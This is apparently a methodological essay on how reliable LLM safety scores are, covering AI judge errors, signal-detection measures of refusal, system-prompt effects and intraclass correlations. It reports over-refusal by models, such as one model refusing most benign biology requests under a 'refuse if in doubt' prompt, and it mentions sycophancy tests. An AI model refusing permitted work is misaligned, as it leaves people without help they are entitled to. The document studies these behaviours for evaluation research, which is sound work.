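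Judge errors that vary from one run to the next look like random sampling by the model. In Messing's data, the same judge with the same instructions and temperature gave two different labels to the same answer roughly 3% of the time. A study that samples several answers to a query and labels each one once would count these changes as differences between the answers. Labelling each answer twice separates the two sources. The judge's noise variance is half the share of answers that get conflicting labels, and subtracting it from the variance between answers to the same query leaves the part that comes from the model.

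Errors that a judge makes every time are harder to notice. If a judge consistently misreads the answers to certain queries, those queries look unusually risky or safe, and the error is counted in the query component. If Messing had used only one judge, the 44.2% for the judge-pair combination would have merged with the 17.9% for pairs, and about 70% of the apparent differences between pairs would have been specific to that judge. The rough query ICC of 0.6 for Llama 3.1 8B in Larsen's data may include some of this judge-specific variation, because that estimate relied on a single judge.

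A judge's errors can also make it look as if a system prompt changed the model's failure rate. Suppose a second system prompt leads the model to refuse more gently and offer some general safety advice. The true failure rate stays at 2%, but the judge mistakes the advice for harmful help and flags 8% of safe answers instead of 3%. The reported failure rate rises from 4.5% to 9.4%. An analyst would attribute this rise to the system prompt, and running more queries would make the wrong conclusion look more precise without correcting it.

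The same can happen with over-refusal. The phrase-matching rule that Röttger and colleagues tested mistook condolences for a refusal, so a system prompt that asked for sympathy could increase the measured refusals even if the model answered every question. To find such errors, people need to read both flagged and unflagged answers from each system prompt and compare the judge's error rates across prompts.

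### Why more queries can't settle a ranking

A judge's general strictness affects whether a model passes a fixed threshold. But as with system prompts, a judge can change a ranking only by being stricter with some models than with others. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this difference in strictness for the general quality of answers, using queries from three benchmarks that rely on AI judges. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems on a scale from 0 to 5, three times each. The systems were 14 models, each with three prompt configurations.

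The limit that Hardy and colleagues found for scaffolds applies here too, with judges in their place. More judges average out the interaction between system and judge, $\sigma_{MJ}^2$, but more queries don't. With one judge and unlimited queries, the generalizability coefficient therefore approaches

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MJ}^2}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between systems. The table gives the coefficient for a single judge. The last column leaves out a deliberately weak judge, an old one and a duplicate:

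| Benchmark | 30 queries, all nine judges | Unlimited queries, all nine judges | Unlimited queries, six current judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.463 | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.542 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.737 | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Based on the nine-judge estimates for MT-Bench, two systems must differ by 0.63 points for a single judge to distinguish them reliably with 30 queries. The threshold falls to 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80 queries, and would be just under 0.5 with unlimited queries. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench. After conversion to the same scale, their median was 0.17 points, and all were below the 80-query threshold.

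Better scoring methods raise the limit. Anand's main analysis used a generic scoring guide. Using MT-Bench's own instructions, finer scale and reference answers instead raised the limit from 0.623 to 0.798 on the same material with the same eight judges. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the limit rose to 0.986. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, so testers need to run both orders.

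Having a judge choose between two answers could help rank models by safety, but it can't show how often either model fails. A failure rate requires a verdict on each answer, as in the method with the lower limits. Anand's figures also come from tests of quality, so the limits for refusals may differ. Messing's AILuminate analysis doesn't settle this, because it includes answers from four models but has no term for a judge being stricter with one model than another.

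Such an effect is plausible in safety tests. A judge that flags all advice on safer drug use, as Anthropic's strict grading often did for Fable 5.1, would penalize models that tend to give it. A more permissive judge might rank those models above ones that simply refuse. Adding more drug queries would not resolve this disagreement.

### Agreement between judges and correct labels

Averaging several judges makes a score depend less on which judges the tester happened to choose, but it doesn't remove mistakes that the judges share. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$, the average over $k$ judges has error variance

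$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, even an unlimited number of them would remove only half of the variance. Zhao, Shin and colleagues warn that biases and correlations among judges can amplify errors. Their method for combining judges' scores models both, and it reduced the error of the combined scores by up to 25%. Choosing judges from different developers may also help. In a test with five open models, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed roughly twice as much as judges from the same family.

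Averaging across judges can also hide serious disagreement between them. In another of Messing's tests, three judges compared pairs of answers on political subjects. Across different instructions and temperatures, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first answer in 5% to 15% of comparisons, GPT-4o in 22% to 34% and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55% to 71%. The overall average was 34%, which Messing describes as an average of three incompatible answers. A narrow error bar around 34% would not have shown which judge was right.

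Anand tested how far reliability and correctness differ on SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by human experts. Going from one judge and 10 articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised the generalizability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The rank correlation between the judges and the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710 and then levelled off. The judges picked out the experts' top three systems at most about a third of the time. Some of the remaining gap may come from the experts, whose rankings varied more from rater to rater than the AI judges' did.

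Averaging across judges can still bring labels closer to human judgement when the judges make different mistakes. In Messing's Chatbot Arena data, it raised agreement with human votes by 5.5 percentage points. In a test of political favourability with 50 answers and nine human raters, it raised agreement with the human majority from about 77% to 80%. The gain was small, and Messing could measure it only because he had human labels.

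Human labels also make it possible to correct a safety score. Solving the earlier formula for the true failure rate gives

$$p = \frac{\text{reported rate} - f}{1 - f - m}$$

With the earlier invented values, this correction turns the reported 4.5% back into 2%. The true false-alarm rate in that example is 3%. If people had estimated it at 2%, the corrected rate would be 3.3%, and if they had estimated it at 4%, 0.7%. Measuring a 3% false-alarm rate to within 1 percentage point would take about 1,100 answers that people had found safe. AILuminate's published method uses the same two error rates to put bounds on a model's score, but its public leaderboard shows only a grade.

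A tester with a smaller budget can start by having people label the answers on which judges disagree. In the favourability test, Messing divided the 50 answers into thirds by how much their labels varied across judges, wordings and temperatures. The AI labels matched the human majority 100% of the time in the most stable third, 79% in the middle third and 55% in the least stable. The perfect match in the most stable third may not carry over to safety tests, where judges could all miss the same kind of harmful answer, so people should also label some of the answers on which every judge agreed.

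## How much do safety scores move when the system prompt changes?

Changing the system prompt can leave a model's refusal rate almost unchanged or move it by more than 80 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the prompt tells it when to refuse. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models with 72 short system prompts. The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused any request, and had much less effect on how well they distinguished unsafe requests from safe ones.

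### Recognizing harm and being ready to refuse

A model can refuse more harmful requests because it recognizes them better or because it refuses more of everything. Its refusal rate on harmful requests isn't enough to distinguish the two. Signal detection theory, a method from research on perception and memory, separates them by using the refusal rate on safe requests as well.

The theory assumes that a model gives every request a harm score and refuses when the score passes a threshold. The scores for safe and unsafe requests form two bell curves of equal width, with the unsafe curve centred higher. Discriminability (d′) is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations. The refusal criterion (c) is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between them. The model makes fewer errors when d′ is higher, and it refuses more requests, both safe and unsafe, when c is lower.

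If $H$ is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and $FA$ is the share of safe ones, then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.16)$ is about −1. Since $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, Gupta and Tanwisuth add half a refusal to each count and one request to each total.

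Llama 2's results on XSTest show why both d′ and c are useful. It fully refused 199 of 200 unsafe requests and 38% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.7 and a c of about −1.1. The averages in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study were a d′ of 2.37 and a c of 0.43, equivalent to refusing 77% of unsafe requests and 5% of safe ones. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests and judges, but it suggests that Llama 2 was only slightly better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones than the average in the other study, and far more likely to refuse.

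### What the 72 prompts changed

Each of the eight prompt families sets a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Every family has three levels of clarity, with three paraphrases at each level. A vague prompt only names the priority, as in "Be safety-first when responding." An explicit prompt also states when the priority applies, and the third level adds a fallback for uncertain cases.

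For the analysis of refusals, ten open models responded to 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. The requests came from XSTest and HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. Three commercial models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were tested on only 28 to 30 of the XSTest requests because of cost.

The average c was lowest under the Refuse prompts, at 0.302, and highest under the Answer prompts, at 0.553. All 13 models had a lower c under Refuse than under Answer. The average c also fell as prompts became clearer, from 0.506 under vague prompts to 0.435 under explicit ones and 0.363 with a fallback. The average d′ at these three levels was 2.36, 2.35 and 2.41, differences small enough to be chance. It differed somewhat between prompt families, most clearly between Answer (2.46) and Evidence (2.25), but the direction of such differences varied from model to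 model.

The clarity result may partly reflect the prompts' content. The vague Answer prompts don't mention refusing, while two of the three fallback versions include an instruction to refuse if a request is harmful or unsafe to answer. The fallback versions in several other families also mention refusal. A model that refuses more under the fallback versions could simply be following this extra instruction.

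A lower d′ also doesn't always mean that a model has become less safe. The analysis groups together all answers that aren't refusals, including clarifying questions and safe alternatives. If a model responds to a harmful request by asking what the user needs, that counts as a missed refusal even though the model has given no harmful help. The Clarify prompts raised the share of clarifying questions from 32% to 47% across all answers in the study, including those to a benchmark of conflicting instructions.

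### From partial η² to shares of variance

Gupta and Tanwisuth report the size of each effect as a partial η² (eta squared), which compares an effect's sum of squares with what the statistical model leaves unexplained:

$$\eta_p^2 = \frac{SS_{\text{effect}}}{SS_{\text{effect}} + SS_{\text{remainder}}}$$

For the prompt family, this was 0.286 for c and 0.080 for d′, and for clarity it was 0.188 and 0.014. The denominator leaves out the differences between models, which are by far the largest part of the total variance, so the first figure does not mean that prompt families explain 29% of the variance in c.

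The published F values make it possible to calculate the ordinary shares. An F value is the mean square of an effect divided by the mean square of the remainder. Multiplying it by the effect's degrees of freedom therefore gives the effect's sum of squares, in units of the remainder's mean square. The sums add up to the total because every model went through every family and clarity level, giving 13 × 8 × 3 = 312 values of c and of d′. The shares in this table are arithmetic from those F values and do not appear in the paper:

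| Source | Degrees of freedom | F for c | Share of variance in c | F for d′ | Share of variance in d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 12 | 395.0 | 91% | 258.0 | 91% |
| Prompt family | 7 | 16.61 | 2% | 3.62 | 0.7% |
| Clarity | 2 | 33.67 | 1% | 2.01 | 0.1% |
| Remainder | 290 | – | 6% | – | 8.5% |

These are shares of the variance among 312 summary values, each based on many answers. They can't be compared directly with shares of response variance, which also includes differences between queries and between repeats.

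Models account for so much of the variance partly because the study included very different ones, with average d′ ranging from 0.98 to 4.08. A tester who cares about a single model can leave out the model row. Prompt family then accounts for about 25% of the remaining variance in c, clarity for 14% and the remainder for 61%. With only the ten fully tested models, the figures are 29%, 18% and 52%. For d′, with all 13 models, the remainder is 91%, so a prompt's family and clarity help very little in predicting how well a model will discriminate under it.

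The remainder includes both noise and any interaction between model, family and clarity, because Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistical model simply adds their separate effects. If a Refuse prompt affects Claude more than Qwen, for example, the difference counts as remainder. They collected only one answer for each combination of model, prompt and request, so these interactions can't be separated from chance.

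### How a 2% share can change refusals

The formulas for d′ and c can be turned around to give refusal rates, with $\Phi$ as the reverse of $z$:

$$H = \Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right) \qquad\qquad FA = \Phi\!\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right)$$

At the average d′ of 2.37, moving c from 0.302 (Refuse) to 0.553 (Answer) lowers refusals of unsafe requests from about 81% to 74%, and refusals of safe requests from about 7% to 4%. So although the system prompt accounts for only 2% of the variance in c, changing it can increase the share of unsafe requests that the model doesn't refuse by more than a third, from 19% to 26%.

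A model that better distinguishes safe from unsafe requests loses fewer percentage points from the same change, but its missed refusals grow by a larger factor. A developer testing a model with a d′ of 4 would report that it misses 4.5% of unsafe requests with one kind of prompt and 7.4% with the other.

The averages for the three clarity levels also give the scale of the sums of squares, so one can estimate standard deviations. For c, the standard deviation is about 0.5 between models and about 0.16 between the 24 combinations of family and clarity within one model. For a model with average d′ and c, a shift of 0.16 in c changes the refusal rate on unsafe requests by about 5 percentage points. The usual standard error for 600 unsafe requests would be about 1.7 points, but it leaves out this variation. Some of the 0.16 is due to chance, especially for the three commercial models.

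### How dependable these estimates are

The commercial models' results are the weakest part of the study. Only 28 requests were given to all 13 models, and 8 of those were unsafe. With three paraphrases of each, a model gives 24 answers to unsafe requests per condition. If it would otherwise refuse all 24 and none of the safe requests, a single missed refusal raises its c by about 0.25, as much as the average difference between the Refuse and Answer families. When Gupta and Tanwisuth repeated the analysis for all models on those 28 requests, prompts still affected c more than d′, but the partial η² of clarity for c fell to 0.098.

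Gupta and Tanwisuth pooled the three paraphrases before fitting the model, so their results don't show how much the choice of paraphrase matters. An operator uses only one prompt, and c for a single prompt would probably vary by more than 0.16.

The first labels came from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that was also one of the 13 under test. It read the answers without the requests. Three versions of its instructions produced the same label for 75% of answers, and a panel of judges settled most of the others. One person then labelled 105 answers from the commercial models and agreed with the final labels on 68.6% of them.

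That figure covers all six categories of answer, and most of the disagreements were about whether an answer counted as safe help. The published breakdown implies roughly 87% to 90% agreement on just whether an answer was a refusal. But of the 27 answers that the person considered safe help, the automated pipeline labelled 6 as refusals, so a system prompt that encouraged safe alternatives could appear to increase refusals.

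### When the prompt says to refuse if in doubt

*RefusalBench* reports much larger effects from a smaller test. Five models answered 36 biological research requests, split evenly between benign, borderline and dual-use (useful for both research and harm). The benchmark's main system prompt asks the model to act as a helpful computational biology assistant and give complete answers. The researchers compared it with four alternatives: no system prompt, a persona of a senior researcher who uses judgement about risk, a statement that the user is a credentialed scientist doing approved work, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt. They sampled five answers to each request at temperature 0.7.

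The table gives refusal rates in percent. The last column is a calculation from those rates, which treats the five conditions as equally common:

| Model | Main prompt | No prompt | Researcher persona | Approved user | Refuse if in doubt | System prompt's share of response variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.2 | 94.4 | 97.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 87.2 | 80.6 | 0.5% |
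| DeepSeek R1 | 0.0 | 15.0 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 31.1 | 12% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.6 | 30% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 86.7 | 83% |

The same five conditions account for between 0.5% and 83% of response variance, depending on the model. The 83% is for Nova Pro, where one prompt causes nearly all of the effect. Without that prompt, the share falls to about 0.5%. Messing's fifth wording on MMLU had a similar influence on his results.

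Nova Pro's 86.7% refusal rate also can't come only from getting better at telling benign requests from the rest. Even if it refused every borderline and dual-use request, it must also have refused at least 60% of the benign ones to reach that rate. It had refused almost nothing under the main prompt. This fits Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that safety instructions make models more ready to refuse.

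The instruction also changed the ranking of the models, moving Nova Pro from last place to second, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Testing the models under any one of the other conditions would not have revealed this change.

The Claude models' scores hardly changed, but Opus 4.7 already refused 97% of requests under the main prompt, so its score could not go much higher. Both models refused every borderline and dual-use request under all five conditions, so any change came from benign requests. Most of their refusals were blocks by Anthropic's content filter. The researchers conclude that a filter outside the model makes many of these decisions, which a system prompt may be unable to influence. Gupta and Tanwisuth, by contrast, did not score empty responses that a provider had blocked. If a provider's filter blocks many requests, counting those blocks as refusals could make a model look very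 steady, while excluding them could remove the evidence of its refusals.

Telling Sonnet 4.6 that the user was a credentialed scientist seemed to backfire, raising its refusals of benign requests from 41.7% to 61.7%. The researchers describe the difference as real and say that the confidence intervals don't overlap, but the intervals in their table, 30% to 54% and 49% to 73%, do overlap. Each rate is also based on repeated answers to just 12 requests, so this result needs a larger test.

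A fault in one judge at first made it look as if telling DeepSeek R1 to refuse when in doubt reduced its refusals. Of the answers it graded, the judge marked 58% as non-responsive, although many contained long technical explanations. The main test counted non-responsive answers as refusals, which gave a refusal rate of 93.3% without a system prompt and 77.2% with the instruction. After the researchers stopped counting non-responsive answers, the rate roughly doubled with the instruction, from 15.0% to 31.1%.

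### When the prompt defines what to refuse

Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts mostly leave the model to decide what is harmful. Operators often add rules in their prompts, for example that a bank's assistant should discuss only banking. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well models follow such rules. They wrote system prompts for 21 assistants, including one for a bank and one for medical appointments, and asked relevant questions as well as off-topic ones from MMLU. The off-topic questions were harmless, so refusing them shows obedience to the operator rather than safety in the usual sense.

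In one experiment, they split each system prompt into eight paragraphs and added them one at a time. The table compares the first paragraph alone with the full prompt. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates, with off-topic questions in place of unsafe requests and relevant questions in place of safe ones:

| Model | Off-topic questions refused | Relevant questions refused | d′ | c |
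|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% → 71% | 0.5% → 4% | 1.7 → 2.3 | 1.7 → 0.6 |
| Phi-4 15B | 44% → 84% | 4% → 10% | 1.6 → 2.3 | 0.9 → 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% → 95% | 21% → 26% | 1.8 → 2.2 | −0.1 → −0.5 |
| Mistral 24B | 89% → 99.9% | 9% → 28% | 2.5 → 3.6 | 0.0 → −1.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30% → 82% | 23% → 29% | 0.2 → 1.5 | 0.6 → −0.2 |

All five models became more ready to refuse, as in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, but their discriminability (d′) also improved, probably because they had no way to identify the off-limits questions until the prompt specified them. An operator's prompt could also raise d′ on a safety test if it explained which requests were harmful in that setting. The small effects on d′ in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study may be limited to prompts that add little new information.

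Lei and colleagues always added the paragraphs in the same order, so their experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of content. But the results suggest that content matters more. For Llama, the second and third paragraphs together raised the refusal rate on off-topic questions by about 1 point, while the fifth raised it by 41 points. The last two paragraphs lowered it from 85% to 71%.

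Mistral's wrongful refusals of relevant questions tripled with longer prompts, though Lei and colleagues describe the effect on these questions as marginal. Some of the other changes may not come from the prompts, because Qwen accepted 71% of the relevant questions with all eight paragraphs but 85% in the main test, which apparently used the same full prompts.

Llama refused only 4% of off-topic questions disguised to look relevant in the main test. Adding a reminder after the user's question to focus on the system prompt raised the refusal rate to 85%. The system prompt already contained the rules, so its effect on the answers doesn't depend on its wording alone.

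### Earlier comparisons

A safety prompt can change refusals in unexpected directions. In *How Are LLMs Mitigating Stereotyping Harms?*, Leidinger and Rogers (2024) asked seven open models to complete questions about 171 social groups, such as why a certain group behaves as it does. They ran each question with and without a safety system prompt, and detected refusals both with a list of typical opening phrases and with a small classifier.

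With the safety prompt, Mistral's refusals fell from 62% to 45% when measured by the phrase list and from 37% to 24% when measured by the classifier. But a measure of how favourably the answers described each group rose from 22 to 42, and the number of toxic answers fell from six to three, so the answers didn't necessarily become worse. The prompt may have led Mistral to answer politely where it would otherwise have refused.

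For Llama 2, refusals rose from 72% to 99% when measured with the phrase list but fell from 72% to 51% when measured with the classifier. Leidinger and Rogers limited answers to 20 tokens, which may have made some difficult to classify.

Xie and colleagues also recognized in 2024 that system prompts and similar settings could affect a safety score. But in SORRY-Bench's main comparison, the few models with a system prompt didn't all have the same one. The prompt for the Vicuna models, for example, described an assistant giving "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". Some of the difference between these models' scores could therefore come from their prompts.

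They also tested leaving out the hidden markers that normally separate the user's message from the model's answer. The share of unsafe requests that Llama 2 and Gemma fulfilled rose by 7 to 30 points, while the Llama 3 models changed little. Mistakes in the other text around a query can affect safety scores as much as the system prompt does.

### What is still missing for operators

Gupta and Tanwisuth's prompts contain at most a few sentences, and each sets one priority. Operators' prompts often combine a role, permitted topics, style rules and safety instructions, and the model may also see earlier messages or retrieved documents. Gupta and Tanwisuth say they don't know whether their findings extend to such settings. They mention RealGuardrails, a 2025 benchmark with system prompts adapted from deployed assistants, as an example of more realistic material.

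Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 without a system prompt and with one close to the prompt on claude.ai. With the prompt, the model gave far fewer harmful answers, while over-refusal rose only from zero to 0.34%. If harmless responses are counted as refusals, a change in c alone could produce nearly the same figures, so they don't establish that the prompt made the model better at recognizing harm. With d′ held constant, over-refusal without the prompt would have been about 0.01%, which a test could easily record as zero. When rates are this close to 0% or 100%, a tester would need a very large number of safe requests to tell a better model from a more cautious one.

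These studies also don't report separate variance components for system prompt, query and repeat on a safety test. Gupta and Tanwisuth test many prompts but don't repeat runs. The RefusalBench experiment ran every request five times under every condition, and its results are public, so a researcher could use them to estimate all the components. The estimate for system prompts would still depend on five conditions, one of which explicitly tells the model to refuse. Including that condition would probably exaggerate how much ordinary operators' prompts differ, while excluding it would hide the effect of such an instruction for operators who use one.

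## What does an intraclass correlation say about carrying a score over to another system prompt?

An operator reads that a model failed on 10% of harmful requests, but the tester used a different system prompt from the operator's own. The operator may want to know whether the same requests will fail, whether the safest of several models will still be the safest, or whether the failure rate will still be about 10%. No single intraclass correlation (ICC) answers all three questions, because each one compares a different kind of pair:

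| What should carry over | What the ICC compares | Value that favours carrying over |
|---|---|---|
| Which queries fail | Answers to the same query under different system prompts | High |
| The order of the models | Scores of the same model under different system prompts | High |
| One model's failure rate | Answers to different queries under the same system prompt | Low |

A score with a high ICC in the last row is less likely to carry over to another system prompt. Answers to unrelated queries can only resemble each other if the system prompt has shifted them all in the same direction, and another prompt may not shift them that way.

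These ICCs are easy to confuse because many papers call a query a "prompt". *RefusalBench* gives an ICC of about 0.022 for "prompt identity", where the prompts are its 141 research requests. An operator who mistook this for a system-prompt ICC might expect refusal rates to stay much the same, but in the benchmark's comparison a single instruction changed some of them drastically.

### Do the same queries fail?

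The invented model from earlier fails on 10% of answers and has a query ICC of 0.5 across system prompts. By the formula for repeated runs, a query that failed under one system prompt has a chance of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55%, of failing under another randomly chosen one. A query that got a safe answer under the first prompt has only a 5% chance of failing under the other. Failures found under one system prompt therefore help predict which queries will fail under another.

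The 55% should be compared with the chance of a second failure under the same prompt, because a query that failed once won't always fail again. For two repeats under one prompt, the ICC was 0.72, which gives a 75% chance of a second failure. So if 45% of the failures disappear when a tester changes the system prompt, more than half of those would have disappeared even without the change. Larsen estimated that, in a real safety test, judging each query by a single answer misclassifies 7.6% of queries. A tester who compares single answers under two prompts should therefore rerun the original prompt to see how many labels change without new instructions.

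A query ICC from a study with only one system prompt will usually overstate how well a score carries over to another prompt, because it includes the interaction between query and prompt. For the invented model, the ICC would be about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Mustahsan and colleagues used one standard prompt in their capability tests of agents. They call an ICC of 0.75 or more good reliability and one between 0.5 and 0.75 moderate, but these labels apply to rerunning the same agent with the same prompt.

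Even when the query ICC is high across many system prompts, the failure rate can change a lot from one prompt to another. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 queries under one system prompt, and on the same 100 plus 100 others under a second. The failure rate doubles, but the mean-square method gives a query ICC of about 0.62 and a system-prompt ICC of only 0.04. The query ICC is high because most queries got the same label under both prompts. It would be just as useful to a developer looking for weak topics if the failure rate had not changed.

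### How far can one model's failure rate move?

In the invented example, the system-prompt ICC of 0.02 is the relevant one for the failure rate. It means that a thousand queries under one system prompt give only as much information as about 48 independent answers. With that many answers, a 95% interval around a 10% failure rate extends about 8.5 points either way.

That interval is for the average over all system prompts, but an operator uses only one. If the variance between prompts is 0.0018, the difference between the rates under two randomly chosen prompts has variance 2 × 0.0018, since each prompt contributes its own deviation from the average. The standard deviation is

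$$\sqrt{2 \times 0.0018} = 0.06$$

or 6 percentage points. In about a third of such pairs, the two rates differ by more than that.

Subtracting two standard deviations from a measured failure rate of 10% gives −2%, which is impossible. Working in log-odds avoids this problem. The variance of 0.0018 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 in the log-odds of the failure rate. A rate of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, so if the prompts' log-odds follow a bell curve around that value, 95% of them lie between −3.18 and −1.22, which correspond to failure rates of about 4% and 23%.

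This is a prediction interval, a range for the failure rate under one new system prompt. Testing more prompts narrows the confidence interval for the average, but it can't make the prediction interval narrower than 4% to 23%, because the prompts differ. If 50 operators each wrote a prompt, the worst would be about 2.25 standard deviations above the middle, with a failure rate near 25%.

In practice the tester doesn't know the middle of the distribution either. With $S$ tested prompts, the average $\bar{x}$ of their log-odds and a standard deviation $s$ estimated from them, the interval is

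$$\bar{x} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{S}}$$

The 1 under the root stands for the new prompt's own deviation and the $1/S$ for the uncertainty in the average. The multiplier $t$ approaches 1.96 when there are many prompts but is 2.78 for five, because five prompts give only a rough estimate of $s$. The table assumes that each tested prompt had enough queries for its rate to be nearly exact:

| What the tester knows | 95% range for a new system prompt |
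|---|---|
| The middle of the distribution (10%) and the spread (0.5) | 4% to 23% |
| The rate under one prompt (10%), with the spread known from elsewhere | 3% to 31% |
| Five prompts, with an average of 10% and an estimated spread of 0.5 | 2% to 34% |

A tester with one prompt and no outside information about the spread can't calculate an interval at all.

When failures are rare, the ICC can also be low even if the failure rate changes by a large factor between system prompts. With the same spread in log-odds, a model that typically fails 1% of the time would have a system-prompt ICC of only about 0.002. Its failure rate would still range from about 0.4% to 2.6%, so one operator could see more than six times as many failures as another.

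The spread of 0.5 is invented and may be too small for some changes of prompt. Anthropic reported that 0.47% of Claude Fable 5.1's responses were harmful with the claude.ai prompt and 5.33% without it, a difference of about 2.5 in log-odds. If the spread were 0.5, a difference that large would be about three and a half standard deviations of the difference between two random prompts, so it would almost never occur. Having no prompt isn't a random draw from operators' prompts, so this pair can't provide a better estimate of the spread. But it is a reason not to treat 4% to 23% as typical of real models.

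The 13-model study by Gupta and Tanwisuth gives a rough range for how much refusal rates vary with the prompt, based on real refusals. Across its 24 combinations of prompt family and clarity, one model's refusal criterion (c) had a standard deviation of about 0.16. Under 95% of such combinations, a model with average discriminability would refuse between 67% and 86% of unsafe requests and between 3% and 10% of safe ones. Part of this range comes from chance, but each combination pooled three paraphrases, so an operator's single prompt could produce more extreme refusal rates.

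### When an average over models hides the change

A study may also report how much a condition changes scores on average across models. This average can be close to zero even when individual models change a lot, if some become safer and others less safe.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* varied the scaffold, which is the software around the model, instead of the system prompt. The scaffold's average effect explained 0.5% of the variance in single safety labels, and adding its interactions with model and benchmark brings the total to about 3.3%. Given the study's overall safety rate of about 74%, this means one model's score on one benchmark typically moved by about 8 points between scaffolds. DeepSeek V3.2's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, ranged over 47.5 points across scaffolds.

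One scaffold in the study splits a question into parts, gives them to several copies of the model and combines the results. On a sycophancy test, which scores how often a model avoids simply agreeing with the user, this scaffold changed the average score by only 0.2 points. But Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4's rose by 18.8, so the average would have been almost no use to an operator of either model.

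Some of these changes come from the measurement. The scaffold often removed the multiple-choice options before passing the question on, and the study found that removing options alone could change a score by 5 to 20 points. The same arithmetic still applies to system prompts. To predict one model's score on one test, a tester needs the variance of every term that includes the system prompt, not just the variance of the prompt's average effect.

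### Do the models keep their order?

Since only effects that differ between models can change a ranking, Hardy and Kim define a relative and an absolute reliability for tests in which prompts are a sample from a larger set. For models tested under one prompt each, the two ICCs are

$$\mathrm{ICC}_{\text{relative}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_r^2} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{ICC}_{\text{absolute}} = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_P^2 + \sigma_r^2}$$

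where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models, $\sigma_P^2$ the variance that prompts cause in all models alike, and $\sigma_r^2$ everything else, including the changes that affect some models more than others. Only the relative version concerns the order. The absolute version is lower when prompts move all the scores together.

Gupta and Tanwisuth don't report either ICC, but both can be approximated from their F values. For the refusal criterion, the mean square for models was 395 times that of the remainder, and each model had 24 values. The variance between models is therefore (395 − 1)/24, or about 16.4, times the remainder's variance. The same calculation gives 0.40 for prompt family, with 39 values per family, and 0.31 for clarity, with 104 values per clarity level. The relative ICC is 16.4/(16.4 + 1) = 0.94, and the absolute ICC is 16.4/(16.4 + 0.40 + 0.31 + 1) = 0.91.

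So the models mostly kept their order, from most to least ready to refuse, while the prompts shifted nearly all of them in the same direction. For example, 12 of the 13 refused more readily under explicit prompts than under vague ones. For discriminability, both ICCs are about 0.91 because the prompts' shared effect on it was small.

Models can still change order between two conditions when the ICC is this high. If the scores follow a bell curve, the share of model pairs that change order is $\arccos(r)/\pi$, where $r$ is the relative ICC and the angle is in radians. For an ICC of 0.94, this is about 11%, or 8 or 9 of the 78 pairs among 13 models.

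### The same prompts can give a high or a low ICC

The ICC of 0.94 also depends on which models Gupta and Tanwisuth chose, because a wider range of models gives a larger $\sigma_M^2$. If the models' spread were a third as wide, the variance between them would fall to a ninth. The effects of the prompts would not change, but the ICCs would:

| Spread between models | Relative ICC | Absolute ICC | Pairs of models that change order |
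|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 0.94 | 0.91 | 11% |
| Half as wide | 0.80 | 0.71 | 20% |
| A third as wide | 0.65 | 0.52 | 28% |

A customer choosing among the leading models is probably closer to the bottom row than the top one. Researchers who study school tests have long known about this dependence. According to *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a paper on automated essay scoring, earlier work on writing tests established that dependability is a property of the design and the population as well as the instrument.

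RefusalBench compares five models under five system-prompt conditions. The relative ICC, calculated here from the published refusal rates, is about 0.87. Nearly all of this comes from the gap between the two Claude models, which refused at least 80% of requests under every condition, and the other three, which usually refused very few. Without the Claude models, the estimated ICC is zero. Of the remaining three, DeepSeek R1 refused the least under the main prompt, the most with no system prompt, and the least again when the prompt told the models to refuse if in doubt.

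RefusalBench states that the ranking of providers stayed the same under all the alternative prompts. Anthropic did stay first if its two models are averaged, but the order below it changed. Five models and five conditions are too few to estimate an ICC precisely, but they show how much a summary value can depend on one gap.

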